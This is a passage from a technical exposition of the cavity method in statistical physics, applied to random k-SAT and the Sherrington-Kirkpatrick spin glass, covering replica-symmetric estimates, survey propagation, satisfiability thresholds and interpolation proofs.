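This formula's first correction to the crude estimate can be found by hand. Consider two 3-SAT clauses that share one variable. If the variable has the same sign in both, 25 of the 32 settings are solutions, as in the five-variable formula above. If it has opposite signs, 24 are. The mean is 24.5, which is exactly the estimate from independent filters. But the typical value of ln Z depends on the mean of the logarithms, which is ln √(25 × 24) ≈ ln 24.495. Each pair of clauses that share a variable therefore lowers the typical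 ln Z by about 0.000208. There are (3α)²/2 such pairs per variable, so the correction is −0.00094α².

Monasson and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of the random K-SAT model*, worked out this expansion for 3-SAT up to α⁸, and their α² coefficient is −0.000937. At density 3, the crude estimate of the entropy density is 0.293 and their series gives 0.279. With this difference, a typical formula with 1,000 variables has about a million times fewer solutions than the average.

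For random 2-SAT, the formula works at every density up to the threshold. The same argument there gives a correction of −0.0124α², about thirteen times larger, because shorter clauses constrain their variables more. At density 0.6, the crude estimate is 0.5205 and Monasson and Zecchina's series gives 0.515. *The number of satisfying assignments of random 2-SAT formulas* (Achlioptas, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same value for the RS formula and proves the formula correct for every density below 1. The best lower bound previously proved at density 0.6 was 0.072.

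They also proved that the iteration from u = 1/2 converges quickly, and that the resulting distribution matches the distribution of the variables' actual probabilities of being true. At density 0.6, about 30% of the variables appear in no clause and are true with probability exactly 1/2, which produces a spike there. A clause that shares no variables with any other makes each of its literals true with probability 2/3, which produces further spikes at 1/3 and 2/3.

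The entropy density of 2-SAT is still positive at the threshold of one clause per variable. Monasson and Zecchina put it at 0.38 there, which means about 10^166 solutions for 1,000 variables. Just above the threshold there are none. They concluded that the solutions disappear all at once, when contradictory loops of clauses form.

### Adding one spin to a spin glass

The RS equation is simpler in a system where every variable interacts weakly with every other. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model, a spin glass from 1975, each of N spins takes the value +1 or −1 and interacts with all the others. The couplings J_ij are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/N, and the energy is minus the sum of J_ij σ_i σ_j over all pairs. The graph is far from a tree because any three spins form a loop, so independence relies on the couplings being weak, of size 1/√N, rather than on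 distance between spins.

*The cavity method for quantum disordered systems* (2010) sums up the argument as a consistency check: assume that a system of N spins has a certain structure, add one spin, and require the larger system to have the same structure. The calculation starts from the field that the existing spins would exert on a new spin σ₀,

h = J₀₁σ₁ + J₀₂σ₂ + … + J₀_Nσ_N.

Before σ₀ joins the system, the couplings J₀ᵢ are independent of the other spins. If the correlations among those spins are small, h is a sum of many nearly independent terms, so it is Gaussian. Del Ferraro and colleagues check this by computing the moments of h. If m_i is the average value of spin i and q is the average of m_i² over all spins, then h has mean H, the sum of J₀ᵢm_i, and variance 1 − q.

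Adding the spin multiplies the weight of each configuration by e^(βσ₀h). Averaging this factor over the Gaussian h gives e^(βσ₀H + β²(1−q)/2). The second term is the same for σ₀ = +1 and σ₀ = −1 and cancels, which leaves

m₀ = tanh(βH).

H itself depends on which couplings the new spin happens to have. Over all possible choices, it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance q, so H = √q·z for a standard Gaussian z. The new spin is no different from the old ones, and its m₀² must therefore average to q:

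q = E[tanh²(β√q z)].

This single equation replaces the whole message distribution needed for k-SAT, because the shape is already known to be Gaussian and only its width has to be found. For temperatures T = 1/β of 1 or more, the only solution is q = 0, and every spin is +1 half the time. At T = 0.5, starting from q = 1 and substituting repeatedly gives 0.63, 0.56 and 0.54, then settles at 0.53. Each spin then leans towards one value, with a typical |m| of about 0.73, and the direction varies from spin to spin.

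### The spin's own effect on its neighbours

The derivation uses the spins' averages from before σ₀ joined the system. It is tempting to skip this step and write, for every spin in the full system,

m_i = tanh(β · Σ_j J_ij m_j).

This is the naive mean-field equation, and it is wrong for the SK model. Spin i pushes each neighbour j slightly towards agreement with itself if J_ij is positive and towards disagreement if J_ij is negative, changing m_j by about β(1 − m_j²)J_ij m_i. When the neighbours' averages go back into the equation for spin i, they carry this push with them. The total contribution is the sum over j of J_ij × β(1 − m_j²)J_ij m_i. The coupling enters squared, so the terms all have the same sign and add up to β(1 − q)m_i. The corrected equation subtracts this amount:

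m_i = tanh(β · [Σ_j J_ij m_j − β(1 − q)m_i]).

Physicists call the subtracted part the Onsager reaction term and the corrected equations the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer equations. At T = 0.5, β(1 − q) is 0.94, so the part of the field due to a spin's own influence on its neighbours is typically almost as strong as the field they would produce without that influence.

The error is clearest in the transition temperature. Near the transition, the m's are small and tanh(x) ≈ x, so the naive equation becomes m = βJm, where J is the matrix of couplings. For large N, the largest eigenvalue of J is 2, so a non-zero solution first appears at β = 1/2, or T = 2. With the reaction term, the condition becomes 1 + β² = 2β, which gives β = 1, or T = 1, in agreement with the equation for q.

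The naive equation is exact in some systems, such as a ferromagnet in which every pair of spins has the same coupling 1/N. Altarelli solves this model and finds m = tanh(β(m + h)) for an external field h. Each spin's squared couplings add up to about 1/N, so the echo vanishes in a large system. In the SK model they add up to 1, so the echo remains.

BP needs no such correction because the message a spin sends to a neighbour already leaves out that neighbour's influence. When a spin has very many weak connections, the Onsager term accounts for this exclusion, so one number per spin can replace one message per pair.

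### Impossible answers

The RS solution of the SK model gives a value for every equilibrium quantity, and these values are right at high temperature. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick already noticed that the solution goes wrong at low temperature, where its entropy becomes negative.

The entropy density in the RS solution is the average entropy of a single spin given its m, minus a correction for correlations, β²(1 − q)²/4. At T = 0.5 this is 0.368 − 0.221 = 0.147. As T falls to zero, every spin freezes at +1 or −1, so the single-spin entropy goes to zero, while q approaches 1 and β(1 − q) tends to √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. The entropy density therefore tends to −(2/π)/4 = −1/(2π), or about −0.16.

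*Critical properties of disordered XY model on sparse random graphs* (2017) calls this negative RS entropy unphysical for a discrete model. At zero temperature, the entropy is the logarithm of the number of lowest-energy configurations, and it cannot be negative because there is always at least one. For 100 spins, the RS value corresponds to about 10^−7 configurations.

Anyone who solves the RS equations can detect this error without an experiment, because the definition of entropy rules out a negative value. But the RS entropy only becomes negative below T ≈ 0.27, and the solution is already wrong well above that temperature.

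### Errors that grow

A stability test asks what happens to the RS solution after a small disturbance. Suppose the field on each spin i is off by a small amount δ_i, with random sign. The spin's average then changes by β(1 − m_i²)δ_i, and a new spin that receives these changes through its couplings has an error equal to the sum of J₀ᵢβ(1 − m_i²)δ_i. Since the signs are random, the squares add, and each step multiplies the mean squared error by

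β² · E[(1 − m²)²].

Disturbances die out as they spread if this factor is below 1, but even tiny ones grow if it is above 1. Distant spins then influence each other, which contradicts the assumption that correlations are small. In the SK model without an external field, the factor is β² above T = 1, where every m is 0, and it reaches 1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the RS solution gives 1.37. The RS solution is unstable at every temperature between 0 and 1, including the wide range where its entropy still looks reasonable.

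De Almeida and Thouless found this instability in 1978. An external field that favours the same value for all spins lowers the temperature at which the instability starts. The boundary between the stable and unstable regions in the plane of temperature and field is called the de Almeida-Thouless line.

The same test works on sparse graphs. According to *Large connectivity expansion of Ising Spin Glasses on random graphs* (2026), the spin glass phase begins where a perturbation grows as it passes through the cavity equations. For example, suppose every spin has b + 1 neighbours and couplings of ±1/√b. When every m is 0, each step multiplies the squared error by b·tanh²(β/√b). This factor equals 1 at the critical value β = √b·arctanh(1/√b). The critical temperature is 0.80 for b = 2 and 0.97 for b = 10, and it approaches the SK value of 1 as b grows.

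In random k-SAT the messages vary, so the test has no such closed form, but it can be done with population dynamics. Each member of the list gets a small error alongside its value, the chain rule gives the error of each new member, and we track whether the errors grow. We can make a rough estimate by hand for 3-SAT by supposing that every message is 1/2. Changing one incoming message would then change the outgoing one by a sixth as much. A message depends on 6α others on average, so the squared error would grow by a factor of 6α/36 = α/6 per step, and instability would begin at density 6. The real messages are spread out, which lowers the threshold to about 3.86 in the calculation by Montanari and colleagues.

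### BP that stops converging

Each round of BP on a large random formula applies the same update to real messages, so the same calculation predicts the algorithm's behavior. For large 3-SAT formulas below density 3.86, small errors shrink from round to round and the messages can converge. Above that density, errors grow and the messages have no stable fixed point. Anyone running BP can see this failure to converge, even without knowing the right answer.

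The value of 3.86 was calculated for infinitely large formulas, not measured by running BP. *One-step replica symmetry breaking in the language of tensor networks* (2023) compares BP's results on random 3-SAT with exact entropies and probabilities, computed by a counting program and, at low density, by tensor networks. BP's error grows clearly as the density approaches 4.2, where BP either fails to converge or converges to wrong probabilities. Exact counting is possible only for fairly small formulas, and in those a sharp transition at 3.86 would appear blurred.

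Failure to converge isn't proof that distant variables are correlated. In the earlier example of four variables that all prefer to differ, short loops and simultaneous updates were enough to make BP oscillate. Convergence isn't proof of a correct estimate either, as random 4-SAT shows. Montanari and colleagues give these densities:

| Clause length k | Small errors start to grow | RS entropy starts to fail | Satisfiability threshold |
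|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 9.547 | 9.931 |

For 3-SAT, the stability test detects the failure as soon as it begins. For 4-SAT, the RS entropy is wrong from density 9.547, but small errors keep dying out until about 10.2, which is past the satisfiability threshold of 9.931. Between 9.547 and 9.931, the test misses the failure, and by this calculation BP can converge to an entropy that is too high.

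A test with a large disturbance works better. It starts from a random solution of the formula and fixes all the variables at distance ℓ from a chosen variable to their values in that solution. If these values still help to predict the chosen variable when ℓ is large, correlations extend across the formula. Achlioptas and colleagues proved that in 2-SAT below the threshold, even the most unfavourable choice of distant values makes no difference in the limit.

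Montanari and colleagues compute this long-range correlation with a version of population dynamics. Besides the ordinary message, each member of the list has two extra ones, for the cases in which the variable is true or false in the chosen solution. The extra messages start at complete certainty, and the computation tracks whether that certainty fades. In 3-SAT, the remaining correlation rises gradually from zero at density 3.86, so a small disturbance is enough to detect it. In 4-SAT, it jumps from zero to a positive value at 9.38, and a small disturbance misses it. The jump is an early warning, since the RS entropy stays correct between 9.38 and 9.547 even though the solutions there no longer form a single connected group, for reasons the next section explains.

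Like the check for negative entropy, all these tests use only the equations and the algorithm. Each can show that an RS estimate is wrong, but an estimate that passes them all could still be wrong because of a kind of correlation that nobody has tested for.

### Errors that only outside data reveal

The RS solution gives the SK model a ground-state energy, the lowest energy of any configuration, of −0.798 per spin. At zero temperature, each spin points along its field. The cavity field has an average size of E|z| = 0.798, and the other spins' response to the spin adds another 0.798. The energy per spin is minus half the total, because summing over spins counts every pair twice. Nothing about this value shows that it is wrong. The error appears only in comparison with simulations or with Parisi's refined solution, which gives −0.763. The RS value is almost 5% too low.

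The satisfiability threshold of 3-SAT is a similar case. Monasson and Zecchina estimated it by calculating the smallest fraction of clauses that an assignment must violate, which is zero while formulas have solutions and positive above the threshold. For each variable, they tracked how many more clauses are violated when it is false than when it is true, averaged over the best assignments. This average need not be a whole number. Allowing only whole numbers gives a threshold of 5.18 clauses per variable, allowing halves gives 4.82, and progressively finer fractions lower it to about 4.60.

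Experiments at the time put the threshold near 4.2. At density 4.4, the RS formula predicts more than 10^20 solutions for an instance with 1,000 variables, but large random instances at that density almost surely have none.

The RS calculation contains no obvious contradiction at 4.60. The RS entropy there is positive, at about 0.03. The calculation also predicts that about 94% of the variables take the same value in every solution, which is consistent with an entropy of 0.03, since that allows up to 96%. Monasson and Zecchina recognized that the calculation was wrong because the threshold found in experiments was lower. For 2-SAT, the same approach gives the correct threshold of exactly 1.

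Agreement with outside data can also mislead. To check the entropy, Monasson and Zecchina exhaustively counted the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas with 12 to 28 variables and extrapolated to large n. At density 4.17, the result agreed well with the RS value of about 0.1. They conjectured that the RS entropy was exact up to the threshold. A later review, *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems*, placed the breakdown of the RS assumption near 4.0 but still held that it did not affect the entropy. Montanari and colleagues moved the breakdown to 3.86 and found that the refined estimate of the entropy differs from the RS estimate beyond that density.

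The small size of the formulas probably explains the early agreement. In a formula with 28 variables and density 4.17, each variable shares a clause with more than half of the others, so hardly any variables are far enough apart to show long-range correlations.

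## When solutions split into clusters: survey propagation and the satisfiability threshold

The RS equations treat two distant variables as independent. Above density 3.86 in random 3-SAT, such variables are correlated even though only long paths join them. Physicists explain this correlation by the structure of the solution set. At low density, you can get from almost any solution to almost any other through a series of solutions, each differing from the last in only a few variables. At higher density, the solutions fall into separate clusters, and moving between clusters means changing a sizeable fraction of all the variables at once.

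Suppose a formula has two clusters of equal size. Two distant variables, x1 and x2, are each true in 90% of the solutions in the first cluster and 10% of those in the second, and they are independent inside each cluster. Over all solutions, each is true half the time, so if they were independent overall, both would be true in 25% of solutions. In fact both are true in (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%. The value of x1 is evidence about which cluster a solution belongs to, and therefore about x2, however far apart the two variables are.

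One-step replica symmetry breaking (1RSB) repairs this by assuming independence inside each cluster and then adding up the clusters' contributions. Similarly, in the earlier four-variable example, adding the estimates from BP's two leaning fixed points nearly gave the exact Z. But a large formula can have exponentially many clusters, so 1RSB estimates how many there are of each size without listing them.

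The word "cluster" has no agreed definition. Montanari and colleagues define it either as a set of solutions inside which distant variables are nearly independent, or as a set without a narrow bottleneck. They expect the two definitions to agree in many models but cannot prove it, and they point out that the cavity calculation never explicitly uses either one.

### How many clusters, and how large

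Let Z_γ be the number of solutions in cluster γ. The cluster's entropy density is s = (ln Z_γ)/n, and the number of clusters with entropy density s is about e^(nΣ(s)). The function Σ(s) is the complexity. To calculate it, the 1RSB method adds up the cluster sizes raised to a power m:

sum over clusters of (Z_γ)^m = e^(nΦ(m)).

At m = 1 this sum is the number of solutions, and at m = 0 it is the number of clusters. Values in between give larger clusters more weight, but less than m = 1 does. The number m is called the Parisi parameter, after the physicist Giorgio Parisi.

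For example, suppose a formula has clusters of three sizes:

| Number of clusters | Solutions in each | Total solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^5 | 10^17 |
| 10^9 | 10^10 | 10^19 |
| 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

Clusters of 10^5 solutions dominate the sum at m = 0 because nearly all clusters are that size, while clusters of 10^10 dominate at m = 1 because they contain nearly all the solutions. In general, the clusters that maximize Σ(s) + ms dominate. Their entropy density is Φ′(m) and their complexity is Φ(m) − mΦ′(m), so computing Φ(m) for a range of m traces out the whole curve Σ(s).

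In BP, each edge carries one number u, but in the 1RSB calculation it carries a distribution of u over the clusters. To update an edge, we draw one incoming message from each neighbouring distribution, compute u = S/(S + O) as before, and give the result the weight (S + O)^m. We use this weight because the variable and its clauses multiply the size of the cluster by S + O, and the sum weights each cluster by its size to the power m. For a typical formula, population dynamics then needs a list of lists.

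At m = 1, the weighted average of u is E[S]/(E[S] + E[O]). Since the incoming messages are independent, E[S] and E[O] are products of averages, so the weighted averages obey the ordinary BP equations. The RS entropy is therefore still correct when there are clusters, as long as the clusters that dominate at m = 1 exist.

Clusters of a given size stop existing in typical formulas when their complexity becomes negative. Suppose that extra clauses reduce the expected number of clusters with 10^10 solutions from 10^9 to 10^−3. A typical formula then has none, but the RS estimate still includes their expected contribution and so overestimates the entropy. The average number of solutions had the same error, but with individual solutions instead of clusters. The 1RSB estimate of the entropy density is instead the minimum of Φ(m)/m for m between 0 and 1, which is the entropy density of the largest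 clusters whose complexity is not negative.

### The survey propagation update

The calculation is much simpler at m = 0, where every cluster counts equally. A variable is frozen in a cluster if it has the same value in all the cluster's solutions, and free otherwise. At m = 0 the equations for frozen variables do not depend on the messages of the free ones, so each edge needs only a single probability.

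If other clauses freeze x1 and x2 at false throughout a cluster, the clause "x1 or x2 or x3" forces x3 to be true there. Let η(a→i) be the fraction of clusters in which clause a forces variable i in this way. To update it, consider another variable j in clause a, and treat the forcing by j's other clauses as independent from clause to clause. Let A be the product of 1 − η(b→j) over the other clauses b in which j has the same sign as in a, and B the product over those in which it has the opposite sign. A is the probability that no clause forces j to satisfy a, and B is the probability that none forces it to violate a. This gives four cases:

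- j is forced to violate a, with probability A(1 − B).
- j is forced to satisfy a, with probability B(1 − A).
- j is free, with probability AB.
- j is forced both ways, with probability (1 − A)(1 − B).

A contradiction cannot occur in a solution, so we drop the last case and rescale the others. The probability that j is frozen at the value that violates a is then

q(j→a) = A(1 − B) / (A + B − AB).

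Clause a forces i when both of its other variables are frozen at violating values, so for 3-SAT

η(a→i) = q(j→a) · q(l→a),

where j and l are the other two variables. This is survey propagation (SP). Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina (2006), in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*, derive it in the same way for any clause length. They also note that SP is equivalent to BP on variables with three values: true, false and unconstrained.

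Setting every η to 0 always solves the equations and means that no variable is frozen. For a rough picture of the other solution, suppose every message is the same and every variable has 6.3 other clauses of each sign, the average at density 4.2. Then η = 0.16 is a fixed point, because A = B = 0.84^6.3 ≈ 1/3, q = (2/9)/(5/9) = 0.4 and 0.4² = 0.16. In a random cluster, a variable is frozen true with probability 0.4, frozen false with probability 0.4 and free with probability 0.2.

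The number of clusters follows from the Bethe estimate, with clusters in place of solutions. For each variable, V is A + B − AB, with the products taken over all its clauses. For each clause, C is 1 minus the product of its three q's. The complexity is

Σ = E[ln V] − 2α · E[ln C].

With the uniform messages above, Σ at density 4.2 is ln(5/9) − 8.4 · ln(0.936), or about −0.03, so this rough version predicts that no clusters are left. The uniform estimate reaches zero near density 3.96. Real messages vary from edge to edge because some variables appear in more clauses than others. When Mertens and colleagues included this variation by population dynamics, Σ reached zero at 4.267.

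### Why solutions disappear with the clusters

A new clause rules out one eighth of all assignments. It destroys a cluster only if all three of its literals are frozen at false in that cluster, and otherwise it shrinks the cluster. The number of clusters falls as the density rises. While Σ is positive, there are exponentially many clusters, each with at least one solution. When Σ reaches zero, a typical formula has no clusters left and therefore no solutions.

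The surviving clusters are still large just below the threshold. For long clauses, the formulas of Montanari and colleagues describe clusters in which nearly every variable is frozen and each free variable doubles the number of solutions. The number of free variables follows a Poisson distribution with mean n/2^(k+1). With a million variables and clauses of ten literals, a typical cluster has about 488 free variables and 10^147 solutions. The number of solutions therefore falls directly from an enormous value to zero at the threshold. An entropy formula that ignores clusters does not predict this drop.

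Mertens and colleagues call the link between Σ = 0 and the satisfiability threshold "a natural conjecture, totally unproven so far". Their predictions are in the fourth column below. The clustering and condensation densities come from Montanari and colleagues, whose table stops at k = 6. The last column extends the earlier bound, which is based on the average number of solutions, to longer clauses.

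| Clause length k | Clustering | Condensation | Satisfiability threshold | Upper bound from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 | 5.19 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.931 | 10.74 |
| 5 | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.117 | 21.83 |
| 6 | 36.53 | 43.08 | 43.37 | 44.01 |
| 7 | – | – | 87.79 | 88.38 |

Other methods had given less accurate estimates of the 3-SAT threshold. Besides the RS value of 4.60, *The random K-satisfiability problem* lists two earlier replica estimates, 4.48 and 4.396, compared with a measured value of 4.26.

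For large k, the predicted threshold is 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, plus corrections that shrink exponentially with k. This formula without the corrections gives 87.876 at k = 7, close to the numerical value. At k = 3 it gives 4.699, so for short clauses the threshold has to be calculated with further terms or solved numerically. Ding, Sly and Sun have since proved that the predicted threshold is correct for all sufficiently large k, but their proof does not cover k = 3.

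Mertens and colleagues also tested their solution's stability to small disturbances, as in the test of the RS solution. For 3-SAT, the disturbances die out between densities 4.15 and 4.267 but grow below 4.15, so the calculation is self-consistent at the threshold it predicts. The RS estimate of 4.60 would have failed this check. However, Montanari and colleagues found that for some densities and values of m, the 1RSB equations for 3-SAT had only inconsistent solutions, and they suspected that the clusters there might split further.

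### Clustering, condensation and unsatisfiability in 4-SAT

In random 4-SAT, SP first finds clusters at a clause density of 8.297. Up to 9.38, these clusters contain only an exponentially small fraction of the solutions, and nearly all the others form a single large cluster. At 9.38, the clustering threshold, the large cluster breaks into exponentially many, each with an exponentially small share of the solutions. At 9.547, the condensation threshold, the complexity of the clusters that dominate at m = 1 reaches zero, and above it a few clusters hold most of the solutions. The last clusters disappear at 9.931.

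This explains why the RS entropy stays correct between clustering and condensation. With exponentially many clusters, the value of a single variable gives almost no information about which cluster a solution is in, so two randomly chosen variables are nearly independent. But the values of all the variables beyond a certain distance from a chosen variable together identify the cluster and help to predict that variable. That is why the test with a large disturbance detects clustering and a test on pairs does not. Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues define the two transitions this way in *Gibbs States and the Set of Solutions of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. At clustering, a variable becomes correlated with a distant set of variables whose size grows with the formula, and at condensation the correlation appears among any fixed number of variables.

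Above condensation, two solutions drawn at random lie in the same cluster with an average probability of 1 − m, where m is the value that minimizes the entropy estimate Φ(m)/m. Montanari and colleagues give an approximate formula for this m, which yields 0.81 at density 9.7 and 0.33 at 9.9, so the probability of a shared cluster rises from 0.19 to 0.67.

Frozen variables appear at another density. *On the freezing of variables in random constraint satisfaction problems* measures how tightly a variable is held by counting how many other variables must change before it can flip. Beyond the freezing transition, this number grows without limit as the formula gets larger. In 4-SAT the transition occurs at about 9.88 for the clusters that hold most solutions, well after clustering. In 6-SAT it occurs at 39.87, between clustering and condensation. Before these calculations, researchers had often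 assumed that clustering and freezing occur together, as they do in XORSAT, a simpler problem in which every cluster has the same size.

### A threshold that changed with the weights

The first cavity calculations put the clustering threshold of 3-SAT at about 3.92, the point where SP first has a solution with non-zero messages. Mertens and colleagues give 3.927 from population dynamics and 3.923 from an approximate formula. Experiments seemed to support this value. When Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina ran SP on individual large formulas in *Survey propagation*, all the messages went to zero below about 3.9 and converged to a unique non-zero solution above it.

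Montanari and colleagues argued that this answer was correct, but for a different question. SP weights every cluster equally, so small clusters dominate because they are so numerous. Finding where a typical solution lies requires weighting each cluster by its number of solutions, which means using m = 1. The cavity equations at m = 1 first have a non-trivial solution at density 3.86, and for 3-SAT condensation occurs at the same density.

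SP put the clustering threshold too high in 3-SAT, probably because it detects only clusters with frozen variables, and solutions can separate into clusters before any variable freezes. For longer clauses the error goes the other way. SP's value of 8.297 for 4-SAT was far too low, since the clusters that appear at that density hold a negligible share of the solutions.

The two calculations disagree because they assume different weights for the clusters. Both use the cavity equations and treat messages as independent inside a cluster. More precision in the SP calculation would not have revealed the problem. Running SP on real formulas could not reveal it either, because the algorithm uses the same equal weights as the calculation it seemed to confirm. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, the first estimate was defeasible, and an argument about cluster sizes defeated it. The satisfiability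 threshold did not change, because it depends on whether any cluster exists, and m = 0 is the right choice for that question.

### Clusters inside clusters

The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model needs more than one level of clusters. One level raises the estimated ground-state energy per spin from the RS value of −0.798 to about −0.765, but the small-disturbance test still fails inside a cluster, so each cluster must be divided further. A second level improves the estimate again but does not remove the instability.

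Around 1980, Parisi solved the model by allowing infinitely many levels. The overlap of two configurations σ and τ, the average of σ_i·τ_i over all spins, measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they agree on half the spins. The RS solution has one typical overlap, and the 1RSB solution has two, one for pairs in the same cluster and one for pairs in different clusters. In Parisi's solution the overlap takes a continuous range of values, described by a function q(x) instead of a single number q.

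The clusters form a tree, and the overlap between two configurations depends on how recent their last common ancestor is. Among any three configurations, the two smallest overlaps are equal. For example, if configurations 1 and 2 have overlap 0.7 and configuration 3 has overlap 0.4 with one of them, it also has overlap 0.4 with the other.

The resulting ground-state energy is −0.7632. It differs from the one-level value by only about 0.002, while the RS and one-level values differ by 0.033, so most of the RS error comes from ignoring clusters altogether. The entropy also goes to zero at zero temperature instead of becoming negative.

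It is unclear how much of this structure occurs in k-SAT. Montanari and colleagues say that nested clusters on sparse graphs are poorly understood. They believe nesting would not change the clustering and condensation thresholds for k ≥ 4, although it might change other parts of the curve Σ(s).

### Measuring the 3-SAT threshold

Scott Kirkpatrick and Bart Selman measured the 3-SAT threshold in 1994, before any of the cluster calculations. They generated random formulas of several sizes, recorded the fraction that had a solution at each density, and found that the drop from 1 to 0 became steeper as n grew. They then rescaled the density by a power of n so that the curves for different sizes coincided, which gave a threshold of about 4.17. A later, similar fit gave 4.258.

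Exact solvers take exponentially long, so experiments are limited to small formulas and the estimated threshold depends on how one extrapolates. Lundow and Markström (2017), in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, point out that the earlier fits assumed a rate of convergence that later proofs ruled out. They show that for 2-SAT, where the threshold is exactly 1, a smooth curve fits the data for formulas of up to 250 variables well but extrapolates to 1.15.

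For 3-SAT they tested up to four million formulas at each density, with sizes up to 375 variables, and recorded the density at which half of the formulas have a solution:

| Variables | Density at which half are satisfiable |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2897 |
| 150 | 4.2725 |
| 200 | 4.2661 |
| 300 | 4.2621 |
| 375 | 4.2616 |

The half-way density is already below the predicted threshold of 4.267 at 200 variables, and it keeps falling as n grows, apart from some noise at the largest sizes. If it never rises again, the threshold is at most 4.262, slightly below the prediction. Lundow and Markström consider three explanations. The half-way density might not fall steadily with n. The numerical solution of the SP equations might be inaccurate, and they recall that physicists first published 4.256 and changed it to 4.267 after finding that the result was sensitive to the random number generator. Or the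 cavity method might be wrong for k = 3 but right for longer clauses.

The data are not enough to choose between these. The measured width of the transition shrinks like n^−0.625, but this rate cannot hold for large n, because the width has been proved to shrink no faster than n^−0.5. Formulas of 375 variables are therefore too small to show the large-n behaviour, and nobody has proved that the half-way density falls steadily. In 4-SAT it also falls, from 10.000 at 50 variables to 9.941 at 125, but stays above the predicted 9.931. If Lundow and Markström are right, the cavity prediction for 3-SAT would be off by only about 0.1%, but that would still contradict the view in *Message passing in random satisfiability problems* that such thresholds are exact.

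### Finding a solution

Estimating that a formula has solutions does not produce one. Braunstein and colleagues turned SP into a solver by decimation, which fixes variables one group at a time:

1. Run SP on the formula until the messages converge.
2. For each variable, estimate the fraction of clusters in which it is frozen true and the fraction in which it is frozen false.
3. Fix the variables with the largest difference between the two, each to its more common value, and simplify the formula.
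4. Repeat until all the messages are zero, then give the remaining formula to a local search program, which changes variables in violated clauses until none is left.

At density 4.24, they ran this once on each of 50 random 3-SAT formulas of several sizes. The share solved depended on the size of the formula and on how many variables they fixed at each step:

| Variables | Solved, fixing 4% per step | Solved, fixing 0.125% per step |
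|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 8% | 60% |
| 50,000 | 22% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 22% | 100% |

Fixing fewer variables at a time helps because SP can correct its estimates more often. The method works better on larger formulas, as expected, because it neglects loops and loops are longer in larger formulas. A few runs on formulas with up to ten million variables also succeeded. Above 4.24 the solver often failed, but a failure doesn't show that the formula has no solution.

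Anyone can check a solution, so the successful runs also show that formulas with 100,000 variables are still regularly satisfiable at 4.24. Together with Lundow and Markström's conditional bound, they suggest that the threshold lies between 4.24 and 4.262. The predicted value is 0.005 above the top of that range.

BP can also guide decimation, but only while its probabilities are accurate. When Krzakala and colleagues tried this on random 4-SAT, it found a solution in about 40% of runs at density 9.5, between clustering and condensation, and in none at 9.7, above condensation. They attribute SP's advantage to the fact that SP weights every cluster equally. Above condensation, a few large clusters contain most of the solutions, which makes pairs of variables correlated. When clusters are weighted equally, the many small ones dominate, and pairs remain nearly independent.

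SP-guided decimation does not work all the way to the satisfiability threshold, at least for long clauses, though there was hope that it would. Lundow and Markström cite proofs that decimation fails below the threshold whether BP or SP guides it. Samuel Hetterich proved in 2016 that the SP version fails from a density of about 2^k ln k / k when k is large, whereas the threshold is close to 2^k ln 2. For k = 100, the first density is about 7% of the second.

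This gap also exists for other algorithms. In 2010 Amin Coja-Oghlan gave an algorithm that finds solutions at densities up to about 2^k ln k / k, and nobody has a fast algorithm that provably works at substantially higher densities for large k. Guy Bresler and Brice Huang proved in 2021 that no low-degree algorithm can find solutions at densities above about 4.9 times that value. A low-degree algorithm computes each variable's value from a polynomial of limited degree in the description of the formula. This class includes many local methods and message passing with a fixed number of rounds. For k = 100, Bresler and Huang's limit is about a third of the satisfiability threshold.

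The density 2^k ln k / k is also the leading term of the clustering threshold that Montanari and colleagues calculate for large k. But clustering alone cannot explain the difficulty, because random XORSAT also has clusters and linear algebra solves it quickly. The limits for large k also don't apply to short clauses. At k = 3, Bresler and Huang's formula would put their limit above the satisfiability threshold, and the 3-SAT experiments reached more than 99% of that threshold's predicted value.

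## Checking the predictions against proofs

Simulations of random 3-SAT cannot show whether the predicted threshold of 4.267 is exact or about 0.1% too high. Only a proof could settle this, and mathematicians have proved the predictions for several related systems, sometimes decades after the physicists' calculation. Most of these proofs have two parts, one showing that the true value is no higher than the prediction and the other that it is no lower. The first part has been much easier, and a single technique, interpolation, works for both spin glasses and k-SAT.

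### Interpolation in a spin glass

Interpolation gradually changes a system that is too hard to solve into an easy one and keeps track of how ln Z changes on the way. Francesco Guerra developed it for the SK model in the early 2000s. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Choose any number q between 0 and 1, and give each spin i its own random field √q·z_i, where the z_i are independent standard Gaussian numbers.
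2. Build a mixed system in which the couplings have strength √t and the fields have strength √(1 − t). At t = 1 this is the SK model, and at t = 0 the spins do not interact.
3. Compute the average of ln Z per spin at t = 0, which is E[ln(2 cosh(β√q z))].
4. Differentiate the average of ln Z per spin with respect to t. Because the couplings and fields are Gaussian, the result reduces to (β²/4) · [(1 − q)² − ⟨(R − q)²⟩], where R is the overlap of two configurations drawn independently from the mixed system and ⟨ ⟩ is an average.
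5. Add up the changes from t = 0 to t = 1. The term ⟨(R − q)²⟩ is never negative, so leaving it out can only raise the total:

E[ln Z]/N ≤ E[ln(2 cosh(β√q z))] + β²(1 − q)²/4.

The right-hand side is the RS formula for the SK model, and the inequality holds for any number of spins and any q. At T = 0.5, setting q = 0 gives a bound of 1.69, which is the crude estimate from the average of Z. The lowest bound, 1.58, is at q = 0.53. In general, the best q satisfies q = E[tanh²(β√q z)], the same equation that comes from adding one spin in the cavity argument.

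So the RS value of ln Z can be too high but never too low. The bound reverses for the ground-state energy, which is why the RS value of −0.798 lies below the correct −0.763. By step 5, the error is β²/4 times the average squared distance between the overlap and q, so the RS solution is exact for large N if almost all pairs of configurations have the same overlap along the whole path.

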